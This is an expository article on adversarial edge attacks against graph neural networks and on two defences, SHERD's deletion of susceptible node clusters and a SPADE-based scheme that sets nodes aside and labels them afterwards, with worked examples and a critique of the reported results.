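# Defending graph neural networks by removing susceptible nodes or by changing the network

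## How graph neural networks are attacked and where a defence can act

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graph data. A graph is a set of nodes, such as papers, people or bank accounts, and the edges that link them, such as citations, friendships or payments. The GNN computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. GNNs are most often used for node classification, where the classes of a few nodes are known (the topic of a paper, or whether an account is fraudulent) and the network predicts the classes of the rest.

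Using neighbours makes these networks accurate, but it also means that anyone who can add or delete a few edges may change the prediction for a node without touching that node's features. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector.

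Many defences either purify the graph or use a robust architecture. Purification removes nodes or edges, or reweights edges, before the graph reaches the classifier. A robust architecture keeps the graph as it is but changes the network's layers so that a few bad neighbours have limited influence.

### How neighbours enter a prediction

Most work on attacks starts from the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Their two-layer version is

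Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

For a graph with N nodes, the symbols mean the following.

- X is the feature matrix, with one row per node. For a paper, the row might record which words occur in it.
- A is the adjacency matrix, an N × N table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. It enters the formula through Â.
- Â is a rescaled A. First every node gets an edge to itself, which gives Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Then Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), where D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of neighbours plus one. The entry of Â for two linked nodes u and v is therefore 1/√(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ), with d̃ᵤ and d̃ᵥ the entries of D̃ for u and v.
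- W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are the weight matrices, which the network learns in training.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to one.
- Z is the output, with one row per node and one column per class.

The innermost step of the formula multiplies X by W⁽⁰⁾, which transforms each node's features separately. Multiplying the result by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, with weights that need not add up to one. This step is called message passing. The second layer repeats message passing, so the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it.

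Other GNNs combine the neighbours differently. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write the general layer as

hᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ = σ( AGG{ (Âᵥᵤ, hᵤ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾) for u in the neighbourhood of v, including v } )

where hᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ is the representation of node v after layer l, σ is a function such as ReLU, and AGG is whatever rule combines the neighbours. In a GCN, AGG is the weighted sum. A robust architecture often amounts to a different choice of AGG.

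Using information from a node's neighbours can make a network much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 80% for a two-layer GCN, compared with 56% for an ordinary two-layer network that did not use the edges. A defence that removed all the edges would be immune to false ones, but it would also lose that gain in accuracy.

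Much of the evidence comes from Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, with 1,433 word features per paper. Some papers use a variant, Cora-ML, which has about 2,800 papers, and results on the two are not interchangeable.

### One added edge

As a toy example, suppose a network assigns each node to class A or B using a single round of plain averaging. Every node has one score. The network predicts A if the average score of a node and its neighbours is above zero, and B if it is below zero.

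Node *t* belongs to class A and has a score of +0.2. Its two true neighbours have scores of +1.0 and +0.6. The average is (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6)/3 = +0.6, and the network correctly predicts A. An attacker then adds one edge, from *t* to a node with a score of −2, without changing *t*'s own features. The average becomes (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 − 2)/4 = −0.05, and the prediction flips to B.

This attacker could not have changed the predicted class by deleting edges. Without the +1.0 neighbour the average is +0.4, and without either neighbour it is +0.2, which is still class A. Deleting an edge can only remove support that *t* already had, whereas adding one can bring in the most extreme score in the graph. An added edge has less effect when the target has more neighbours. If *t* and ten neighbours together averaged +0.6, the same foreign node would lower the average only to about +0.38.

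Predictions on real networks are nearly as easy to change. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested six optimised attacks that changed a single edge per target on Cora after training. The GCN then misclassified between 26% and 32% of the targets, all of which it had classified correctly before. Some of those targets were already close to being misclassified, because the selection deliberately included nodes with the smallest margin between the correct class and the runner-up.

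### What the attacker may do

Results in this field mean little without the rules under which the attacker worked, and those rules vary a lot from paper to paper.

Attacks on graph neural networks can be divided by when the attacker changes the graph. Evasion attacks change it after training and leave the learned weights as they were, while poisoning attacks change it before training, so the network learns from a corrupted graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is the more realistic setting for node classification, because the network is usually trained on the same graph that contains the nodes to be classified.

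A poisoning attack can do most of its damage through the weights the model learns. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) poisoned Cora-ML by modifying a quarter of its edges, then tested weights trained on the clean graph on the corrupted one, and vice versa. The weights from the clean graph lost very little accuracy on the corrupted graph, but those from the corrupted graph did badly even on the clean one. Cleaning the graph only at prediction time would be too late against such an attack, because the model would already have learned from the corrupted graph.

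Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack, which some authors call local, tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set. A targeted attacker can leave the target's own edges unchanged, because a two-layer network also uses information from the neighbours' neighbours. Such indirect attacks are harder. On Cora-ML, a GCN still classified 1% of targets correctly when Zügner and colleagues manipulated the target itself, and 67% when they worked only through five of its neighbours.

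The budget is the number or share of edges (or features) that the attacker may change. For global attacks, it is usually a percentage of all edges. A 5% budget on Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, allows about 400 changes. For targeted attacks, the budget often depends on the target's degree (its number of neighbours), because the classification of a well-connected node is harder to change. Some studies add further limits, such as Zügner and colleagues, who allowed only changes that left the overall distribution of degrees almost intact so that the tampering would be hard to notice.

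The attacker's knowledge matters most when the network has a defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes against another model, usually an undefended GCN, then applies them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the changes with full knowledge of the defence. Transfer attacks are worth testing because few real attackers would know everything about their target, but they are a lenient test. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked seven popular defences adaptively, and most did little or no better than an undefended network. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because there may be a stronger attack that nobody has found.

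### Four attacks that recur

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, is a targeted attack. It trains a simplified, linear GCN as a stand-in for the victim model, then repeatedly makes the permitted edge or feature change that most favours a wrong class for the target node.

Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) is a global poisoning attack. It differentiates through the training process to estimate how each possible edge change would affect the trained network, makes the most harmful change, and repeats.

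*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a method already used to attack image classifiers, to changing a graph's edges. The attack gives every possible edge change a value between 0 and 1, then adjusts all the values at once to increase the network's errors while staying within the budget. It then uses the values as probabilities to draw the actual changes.

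Geisler and colleagues introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) in 2021 as a successor that uses less memory. It works on one random block of possible edges at a time. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes the procedure as keeping the promising entries of the block and redrawing the rest.

PR-BCD's lower memory use makes it possible to test large graphs. PGD has to store a value for every pair of nodes, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that such an attack needs around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, a citation network of only 19,717 papers. They used PR-BCD to attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes. Both methods remain in use. Because PGD needs too much memory on graphs of realistic size, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to graphs in which two nodes can share several edges.

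Against an undefended GCN, the original papers reported the following.

| Attack | Aim and timing | Budget | Graph | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | targeted, poisoning | target's degree + 2 changes | Cora-ML | 90% of targets | 1% of targets |
| Metattack | global, poisoning | 5% of edges | Cora-ML | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| PGD | global, evasion | 5% of edges | Cora | 81.8% | 72.0% |
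| PR-BCD | global, evasion | 10% of edges | Cora-ML | 82.7% | 64.5% |

The rows show how much more an attacker can achieve by concentrating on one node. Nettack's budget is a handful of changes for most papers, and that is nearly always enough. The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the budgets, graphs and aims differ.

### Why attacks tend to link unlike nodes

Cora is a homophilous graph, meaning that linked nodes mostly share a class, because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. Averaging over neighbours works well on such a graph because most neighbours provide further evidence for the correct class. The toy attack worked by breaking this pattern with an edge from a class A node to a node that looked strongly like class B.

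Optimised attacks also tend to connect dissimilar nodes. Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of the changes Metattack made to Cora-ML added edges between nodes of different classes, and another 15.3% deleted edges within a class. Jin and colleagues write that an early purification method is based on the same two tendencies, to add edges rather than delete them and to link dissimilar nodes.

It also matters a great deal which unlike nodes the attacker links. Zügner and Günnemann tested a simple baseline called DICE, which knows every node's true class and randomly either deletes an edge within a class or adds one between classes. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to only 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. They left open what makes Metattack's chosen edges so harmful.

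Dissimilarity is also a poor sign of an attack in heterophilous graphs, where most linked nodes belong to different classes. Chameleon and Squirrel are two common test graphs of this type. A filter that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes will delete much of the real graph in these cases.

### Where a defence can act

In the earlier example, node *t* has a score of +0.2, its true neighbours have +1.0 and +0.6, and the foreign node has −2. A defender can intervene in four places.

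Deleting the false edge restores the average to +0.6 and does no harm, but the defender has to identify the right edge. If the defender deletes the edge to the +1.0 neighbour instead, the average falls to −0.4, which is worse than the attack alone.

Deleting the foreign node also brings *t* back to +0.6. But that node may be genuine, since the attacker may have forged only the edge. If it is deleted, it gets no prediction, and its real neighbours lose its contribution to their predictions.

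The defender could also delete *t* itself. Researchers who study node removal would call *t* a susceptible node because its representation or prediction changes strongly under a small perturbation. In a network with more than one layer, *t* also passes its corrupted representation on to its neighbours, and deleting it stops that. However, the network then makes no prediction for *t*.

Those three options are forms of purification. The remaining option leaves the graph unchanged and replaces the average with something less sensitive, such as the median. The median of −2, +0.2, +0.6 and +1.0 is +0.4, so *t* stays in class A without the defender having to identify the false neighbour. With two foreign neighbours at −2 the median falls to +0.2, and with three it falls to −0.9, so the attack succeeds once there are as many false scores as true ones. A node with a single true neighbour reaches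 that point after two added edges. The median also reduces the influence of honest neighbours whose scores lie far from the rest.

The two families overlap somewhat, because a network can give a suspicious edge a weight of zero when it combines neighbours, which has the same effect as deleting the edge. A separate approach changes the training. Xu and colleagues trained a GCN on attacked versions of the graph, which cut its error on Cora under their own attack from 28.0% to 22.0%.

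### How to measure success

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on the original graph, and attacked accuracy is its accuracy on the perturbed graph. A defence should raise attacked accuracy without lowering clean accuracy by much.

Many papers report a misclassification rate instead, and the term has two meanings. Zügner and Günnemann define it as one minus accuracy over all unlabelled nodes, so it is well above zero even without an attack. Ngo and colleagues take target nodes that the network classified correctly on the clean graph and measure the share that the attack causes it to misclassify. This version isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a useless defence look good. On Chameleon, the defence GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero under every attack because it pruned every edge in the graph, so false edges could have no effect. The rate does not show how many nodes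 the network classified correctly without edges before the attack, so clean accuracy must be reported with it.

Evaluations of defences that delete nodes also need to report coverage, the share of the original nodes that still receive a prediction. Suppose an undefended network classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly under attack, and a defence removes 20 nodes and classifies 72 of the remaining 80 correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining nodes is 90%, ten points higher than the undefended network's, but it classifies eight fewer of the original 100 nodes correctly.

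## SHERD: deleting clusters of susceptible nodes

Deleting nodes is a blunt way to purify a graph. *Robust Subgraph Learning by Monitoring Early Training Representations* (Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh, 2024) proposed doing this with SHERD (Subgraph Learning that is Hale through Early Training Representation Distances). SHERD attacks one group of nodes at a time, measures how far the network's internal representations move, and deletes the groups that cause the largest shifts unless the rest of the graph depends on them.

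In SHERD, the defender chooses which nodes to delete while the graph is still clean, then trains a GCN on what remains, before any attack. SHERD does not try to find an attacker's edges. In the earlier toy example, it would aim to delete node *t* before anyone added the false edge. SHERD therefore defends against evasion attacks but not against poisoning, which would also corrupt the network it uses for its measurements.

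### How SHERD scores a cluster

The defender first trains a GCN with one hidden layer on the full graph, but stops after τ epochs (rounds of training), well before the network has finished learning. Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh tried values of τ from 10 to 70 and settled on 50 for Cora. They then freeze the weights and compute the hidden representation of the clean graph,

H = σ( A X W⁽¹⁾ )

where A and X are the adjacency and feature matrices as before, σ is usually ReLU, and W⁽¹⁾ holds the partly trained weights of the hidden layer. After this single round of message passing, each node's row in H reflects only the node and its immediate neighbours.

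The next step divides the nodes into B clusters by their features. SHERD runs K-means, a standard method that places cluster centres among the data points. It then assigns nodes to nearby centres so that all clusters end up the same size. Otherwise, a large cluster would shift the representation more than a small one simply because of its size. On Cora, B was 200, so each cluster had 13 or 14 papers and SHERD needed 200 trial attacks instead of 2,708. The drawback is that SHERD must keep or delete a whole cluster. Two papers with similar words can have very different numbers of citations, so one may be much easier to attack than the other.

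Each cluster i then gets two scores. The susceptibility score compares the clean representation with the one that results when an attack hits cluster i alone:

S_suscep(i) = d_R( H with cluster i attacked, H )

The attack is a different version of PGD from the edge attack of Xu and colleagues. It first changes some edges at random, then optimises the features of every node in the cluster. Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh adapted it following *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which provides a standard set of graphs, attacks and defences for comparing methods.

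The performance score measures how much the representation changes when cluster i is missing altogether:

S_perform(i) = d_P( H without cluster i, H )

Both d_R and d_P are distance measures, which may differ. The final score is

S(i) = α · S_perform(i) − (1 − α) · S_suscep(i)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight performance gets relative to robustness. SHERD deletes the lowest-scoring clusters until it has removed a share C of all nodes, the compression ratio. C was 0.4 for Cora and 0.5 for Citeseer, another citation network.

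SHERD scores each cluster while all the others are still in the graph. On Cora, it then deletes 80 of the 200 clusters together, and the scores do not reflect how this changes the neighbourhoods of the remaining nodes.

The term "susceptible" is also somewhat ambiguous here. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks do most damage to the predictions for nodes with few neighbours. By contrast, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives an optimal attack that puts larger perturbations on nodes with many neighbours, whatever the model. The two results are compatible, because a well-connected node can be hard to misclassify and still be a good place from which to disturb others. SHERD's susceptibility score compares representations of the whole graph, so it partly measures how far a disturbance spreads. A well-connected cluster will probably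 score high on both susceptibility and performance, and whether it is kept then depends on α.

### An example with three clusters

Suppose a graph has three equal clusters, P, Q and R, and the defender wants to delete one of them (C = 1/3). The distances below are invented.

| Cluster | Susceptibility | Performance | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.38 |
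| Q | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

For P at α = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.05. P is the most susceptible cluster, but the rest of the graph relies on it, so SHERD deletes Q. At α = 0.2, robustness counts for more and SHERD deletes P. Without a fixed C, the method would keep only the clusters with positive scores, which means R at α = 0.5 and none at α = 0.2.

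The example assumes that d_P is a true distance, which grows as the representation changes. Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh tried seven measures, and Semi-Pearson was the best choice for d_P on three of their four graphs. They define it as the average correlation between each node's row before and after the change. Unlike a distance, a correlation is high when little has changed. If removing P, Q and R left correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the scores at α = 0.5 would be −0.05, +0.25 and +0.35. As written, SHERD would then delete P, the cluster that the others need most, which is contrary to the formula's stated purpose. Their code may reverse the sign, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

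### Results on four graphs

Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh tested SHERD on Cora, Citeseer (3,327 papers in six classes), Mini-Pubmed (2,000 nodes) and Mini-Placenta (5,000 cells from microscope images of placental tissue). They randomly split the nodes of each graph into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The baselines were a GCN on the untouched graph and three simple ways of deleting nodes: at random, by degree, and by lowest average feature value. They also included two existing purifiers, Jaccard filtering and SVD filtering, which edit edges by a fixed rule. The table gives test accuracy in percent without an attack, under DICE, and under PGD.

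| Graph | Attack | Untouched graph | Random deletion | Deletion by degree | Jaccard filtering | SHERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | none | 82.5 | 82.1 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| Cora | DICE | 77.3 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 |
| Cora | PGD | 43.7 | 41.0 | 29.6 | 47.4 | 41.1 |
| Citeseer | none | 72.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Citeseer | DICE | 66.5 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | PGD | 51.0 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 53.6 | 47.5 |
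| Mini-Pubmed | none | 52.3 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 48.4 | 62.8 |
| Mini-Pubmed | DICE | 52.4 | 49.8 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Mini-Pubmed | PGD | 47.4 | 43.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Mini-Placenta | none | 80.4 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| Mini-Placenta | DICE | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Mini-Placenta | PGD | 75.9 | 74.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 83.1 |

SHERD had higher clean accuracy than the untouched graph in all four cases, and higher accuracy under DICE. It did best on Mini-Placenta, where it beat every baseline under all seven attacks in the main comparison. On Cora, it raised accuracy from 23.1% without a defense to 36.9% under FGSM, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and from 18.6% to 34.4% under a random attack.

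SHERD's scores gave no visible advantage against PGD on Cora or Citeseer, even though PGD was the attack used to compute them. Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh chose PGD because they consider it the strongest attack of its type, and they argue that a graph able to withstand it should also withstand weaker attacks. Under PGD, however, SHERD did worse than no defence on both graphs and about the same as deleting nodes at random, with 41.1% against 41.0% on Cora and 47.5% against 47.3% on Citeseer.

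One possible reason is that deleting 40% of a graph leaves many well-connected nodes with few neighbours, which makes them easier to attack. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, on an academic network of 659,574 nodes, an attack that injects new nodes cut a graph attention network's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on test nodes from the lowest-degree third, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on those from the highest-degree third.

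Much of SHERD's accuracy gain under attack is already present without an attack. On Citeseer, DICE lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 6.4 points and SHERD's by 7.5. DICE also lowered SHERD's accuracy more on Mini-Pubmed and Mini-Placenta, and less only on Cora. PGD lowered SHERD's accuracy more on all four graphs. SHERD was usually still more accurate after an attack because its clean accuracy was higher, so the main thing to explain is where that clean accuracy comes from.

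Some of the attacks had almost no effect, so their results don't measure robustness. Under FGA, an attack that uses gradients to pick the edges to change, the undefended network's accuracy on Cora was 82.5%, the same as without an attack. SHERD scored 86.3% under FGA and 86.4% without it. In a separate comparison, Nettack had no effect on any method on Mini-Placenta. It did lower accuracy on Cora, where SHERD scored 31.0% compared with 24.4% for the undefended network.

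The strength of the other attacks is also unclear, because Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh do not report the budgets for these attacks. On Cora, the random attack did far more damage than PGD, which suggests that the attacks did not have comparable budgets.

Deleting nodes by degree reached 86.0% on clean Cora, within half a point of SHERD, and beat SHERD under DICE on both citation networks. The paper does not specify whether this baseline removes the nodes with the most neighbours or those with the fewest. If it removes those with the fewest, its high clean accuracy is easy to explain. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) proves that GNNs tend to misclassify high-degree test nodes less often, however the GNN is trained. Deleting low-degree nodes would then raise accuracy by making the test easier.

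I would put little weight on the exact margins, because the search covered four values of τ, four of B, five of C and 49 pairs of distance measures. That makes 3,920 combinations per graph, before counting α.

The authors report the best-performing setting for each graph but do not say whether they chose it using only the validation nodes. They ran SHERD five times per graph. Under DICE on Cora, it raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was 3.7 points. SHERD's clean accuracy on Mini-Pubmed is 62.8% in one of their two comparisons and 54.1% in the other, and the lower figure is below the accuracy of deletion by degree. Mini-Pubmed is also an odd test because it has only 463 edges. At least 1,074 of its 2,000 nodes have no neighbours, so a GCN classifies them from their own features alone.

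### How many nodes still get a prediction

If SHERD deletes 40% of Cora and the test covers only the nodes that remain, its coverage is 60%. Assuming that it deletes test nodes at the same rate as others, it correctly classifies 0.6 × 86.4% = 51.8% of the original nodes. The undefended network correctly classifies 82.5%. To match that overall, some other method would have to classify the deleted nodes with an accuracy of

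(82.5% − 51.8%) / 0.4 ≈ 77%

With half of Citeseer's nodes deleted, SHERD would correctly classify 39.4% of the original nodes. Matching the undefended network's 72.9% accuracy would require correctly classifying about 67% of the deleted nodes as well.

By the same arithmetic, SHERD could appear to help without improving any predictions. Suppose the undefended GCN already classifies 86.4% of the kept nodes and 77% of the removed nodes correctly. Its average is then 82.5%, and leaving the removed nodes out of the test raises the score to 86.4%. A gap of about ten points between easier and harder nodes would not be unusual. Even without an attack, the graph attention network in Zheng and colleagues' test was 16 points less accurate on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones.

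Whether this applies depends on which test nodes Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh scored, which their description leaves unclear. They write that they tested the model "on both uncompressed and compressed test data", but report one number per method and attack. They most likely tested the undefended network on all the test nodes and SHERD only on those it kept, since they say that they attacked both the original and the compressed graphs, and they list lower memory use during testing among SHERD's advantages. The chosen values of C, 0.4 and 0.5, also fit this reading, because they are the two highest tried and tuning for accuracy on the kept nodes would favour deleting more. But if they deleted nodes only for training and scored the full test set, coverage is 100% and the gain on Cora is real. Scoring the undefended network on the same nodes that SHERD keeps would settle the matter.

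Classifiers that can decline to answer give some idea of what accuracy is good at 60% coverage. In *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option*, Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (2024) trained a graph attention network to abstain on difficult nodes, with no attack involved. Its accuracy rose from 81.65% at full coverage to 92.65% at 60% on Cora, and from 70.12% at full coverage to 81.3% at 50% on Citeseer. Both gains are about 11 points, compared with 3.9 and 5.8 for SHERD. The comparison is rough because the networks and data splits differ and SHERD chooses nodes partly for robustness. Still, if SHERD's figures cover only the kept nodes, its clean accuracy is modest for the number of predictions it gives up.

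Work on abstention also has a better way to report such results. The usual protocol is to rank the test cases and give the error rate at several levels of coverage. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which classifies whole graphs instead of nodes, does this for coverage from 10% to 95%. A similar curve for SHERD, with and without an attack, would show how each further deletion changes the error rate.

How much a missing prediction matters depends on what happens to the node next. Bhaskar and colleagues have in mind cases like a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and refers the patient to a specialist, but few organisations could refer 40% of their cases. In fraud detection, an account deleted from the graph would also escape the detector, which may be the fraudster's goal.

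SHERD makes one permanent set of deletions. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that repeatedly deletes random nodes and edges from the original graph, classifies each resulting graph and takes a majority vote. Random deletion may cut off a malicious node's message. It also makes it possible to guarantee, as SHERD does not, that a certain number of predictions will withstand any attack within the budget.

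### The case for acting on the input

Neshatfar and Yasaei Sekeh prefer to change the graph because they consider many other defences slow and hard to transfer to a different GNN or attack. They count several robust architectures among these, including GNNGuard, which filters edges inside the network. They also think that pruning the graph and the network's weights together limits how well the network generalises. A purified graph is just a smaller graph, so in principle any GNN can use it.

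The argument is reasonable, but the experiments do not test it. Every result comes from a GCN with one hidden layer, the same type of network that SHERD uses to choose the nodes, so there is no evidence that the chosen nodes suit another GNN. The baselines include no robust architecture. SHERD was reportedly faster than some of its baselines and among the best on memory use, but those baselines were other ways of editing the graph.

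Other evidence suggests that neither family is consistently faster. Of the three dedicated defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, only RobustGCN, a robust architecture, could handle large graphs. SVD filtering, a purifier, and GNNGuard could not. They also found that two general techniques, normalising the values between layers and training on attacked graphs, worked with many different GNNs and outperformed the dedicated defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness* presents training strategies that avoid slow procedures and can be added to a wide range of GNNs, including robust ones.

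Joint pruning has undergone harder tests than SHERD. In *Unveiling Adversarially Robust Graph Lottery Tickets*, Dutta Chowdhury, Ni and colleagues (2024) evaluated a joint pruning method against PGD, PR-BCD and adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack on SHERD would be simple to mount, because deletion leaves an ordinary GCN on a smaller graph. An attacker who can see both can use any existing attack on them unchanged.

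Later work still looks for fragile parts of the graph but mostly avoids permanently deleting nodes. Wang (2024), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Training, Defense and Hypergraph Partitioning via Adversarial Robustness*, sets fragile nodes aside, classifies the rest, and uses the original graph to label the nodes that were set aside. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) examines more generally how shrinking a graph affects robustness. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) deletes fragile edges but keeps every node. Removing 20% of Citeseer's edges this way lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%.

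## Spectral fragility scores: setting nodes aside and labelling them afterwards

SHERD may leave a large part of the graph without predictions. Wang's defence, as revised in December 2025, also looks for susceptible nodes, but it removes only 5% of the graph and classifies those nodes afterwards. It finds them with a score called SPADE, which needs no trial attacks.

In *SPADE*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) developed the score for neural networks in general. They consider a network fragile around a data point if it maps that point and its close neighbours to representations that are far apart, because a small change to the input could then cause a large change in the output.

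### How the SPADE score works

The method compares two graphs with the same nodes. The input graph links each node to the k nodes with the most similar inputs. The output graph links each node to the k nodes with the most similar representations in the trained network. If the network kept all neighbours together, the two graphs would look alike.

To compare them, SPADE uses each graph's Laplacian, the matrix L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. If x assigns a number to every node, then

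xᵀ L x = the sum of (x_p − x_q)² over all linked pairs p, q

so this quantity is large when linked nodes have very different numbers. With L_X for the input graph and L_Y for the output graph, SPADE looks for the assignments that make the ratio

xᵀ L_X x / xᵀ L_Y x

as large as possible. Such an assignment differs a lot across links in the input graph and only a little across links in the output graph. This is easiest to achieve where two input neighbours have ended up far apart in the output graph, because the numbers can then change in small steps along the path between them and still add up to a big difference.

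The best assignments are the leading generalised eigenvectors, which solve L_X v = λ L_Y v for the largest values of λ. Each eigenvalue λ is the ratio that its eigenvector v achieves. SPADE places the first r of them side by side, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues:

V = [ v₁√λ₁, …, v_r√λ_r ]

Each node p now has a row V_p, which serves as its position in a new space. The score of an edge is the squared distance between its two ends, and the score of a node is the average over its neighbours N(p) in the input graph:

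SPADE(p) = (1/|N(p)|) · Σ ‖V_p − V_q‖², summed over q in N(p)

A node scores high if the network has pulled it away from the nodes it used to resemble.

Suppose the input graph is a ring of four nodes, a–b–c–d–a, and the network separates a from d, so that the output graph is the chain a–b–c–d. The best assignment is 3, 2, 1, 0. The squared differences across the input edges are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 12. Those across the output edges add up to 3, so the ratio is 4, the largest eigenvalue. If we use only this eigenvector, the edge a–d scores 4 × 9 = 36 and every other edge scores 4. The node scores are 20 for a and d, and 4 for b and c.

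The largest eigenvalue also measures the fragility of the whole network. Cheng and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on how much the network can stretch the distance between any two data points. They define distance as electrical resistance, treating each link as a one-ohm resistor, so two nodes are closer if several paths connect them. Nodes a and d are 0.75 apart in the ring and 3 apart in the chain, so the network has stretched the distance between them by a factor of 4, which equals the bound.

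The proof that links edge scores to stretching holds for edges that line up with a single leading eigenvector. A node score averages over several edges, so the proof does not cover it. Node scores only rank nodes within a graph.

The experiments support the network-level score better than the node-level one. On the image set CIFAR-10, the network-level score fell steadily from 432 for an ordinary network to 79 for the one with the strongest training against attacks. To test the node scores, Cheng and colleagues used an existing method, CLEVER, to estimate how large a change to each of the ten images SPADE ranked as most fragile would be needed to fool the network. If the ranking is right, these estimates should be lower than those for randomly chosen images. With ten-nearest-neighbour graphs, they were lower on five of eight networks, but on the other three they were higher, so the supposedly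 fragile images appeared harder to attack. Ten images is a small sample, but this is weak support for a method that depends on picking the right nodes.

None of these networks was a GNN. *SAGMAN* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the comparison of input and output distances to GNNs, whose inputs include links as well as features. Wang's defence uses the original score.

### Setting aside 5% of Cora

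Wang's defence grew out of work on clustering. In *Mitigating the Impact of Noisy Edges on Graph-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhuang (2024) grouped images of handwritten digits using a nearest-neighbour graph, which always contains some misleading links. They clustered only the most robust images, then assigned every other image to the cluster with the nearest centre. When the first step used 2,000 of the 9,298 images in one digit collection, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 78.9%. No one had attacked the graph, and most of its nodes were fragile.

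The GNN defence sets aside far fewer nodes:

1. Train a GNN on the graph as it stands, including any forged edges.
2. Compute the SPADE score of every node from its inputs and learned representation.
3. Set aside the 5% with the highest scores, along with all their edges.
4. Train a new GNN on the remaining graph and classify the remaining nodes.
5. Go back to the full graph and give each node that was set aside the class of the robust node to which it is most connected.

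Citation edges are unweighted, so the last step is a vote among a node's robust neighbours. For node *t* in the toy example, the vote would be two to one for class A, however extreme the false neighbour's score is. Two forged edges would produce a tie, and three would give B the majority. The median has the same breaking point, but the vote protects only nodes that the fragility score has picked out.

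The defence runs on the attacked graph, so it can be used against poisoning, which SHERD cannot address. However, the scores depend on what the first GNN has learned, and that GNN learns from the forged edges too.

The results for a GCN on Cora are as follows. The counts are worked out from the percentages.

| Graph | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with 5% set aside | Correct test papers |
|---|---|---|---|
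| Clean | 82.49% | 77.11% | 1,640 → 1,533 |
| Metattack | 56.34% | 66.45% | 1,120 → 1,321 |
| Nettack | 62.42% | 74.75% | 1,241 → 1,486 |

Cora's largest connected component, the biggest set of papers joined by citations, has 2,485 papers according to *Robust Graph Neural Networks using Weighted Graph Laplacian* (2022). Wang tested on 80% of these, or 1,988 papers. All six percentages equal a whole number of papers out of 1,988, so they almost certainly come from single runs scored on the full test set. Coverage is therefore 100%, so the gains can't come from leaving out difficult nodes.

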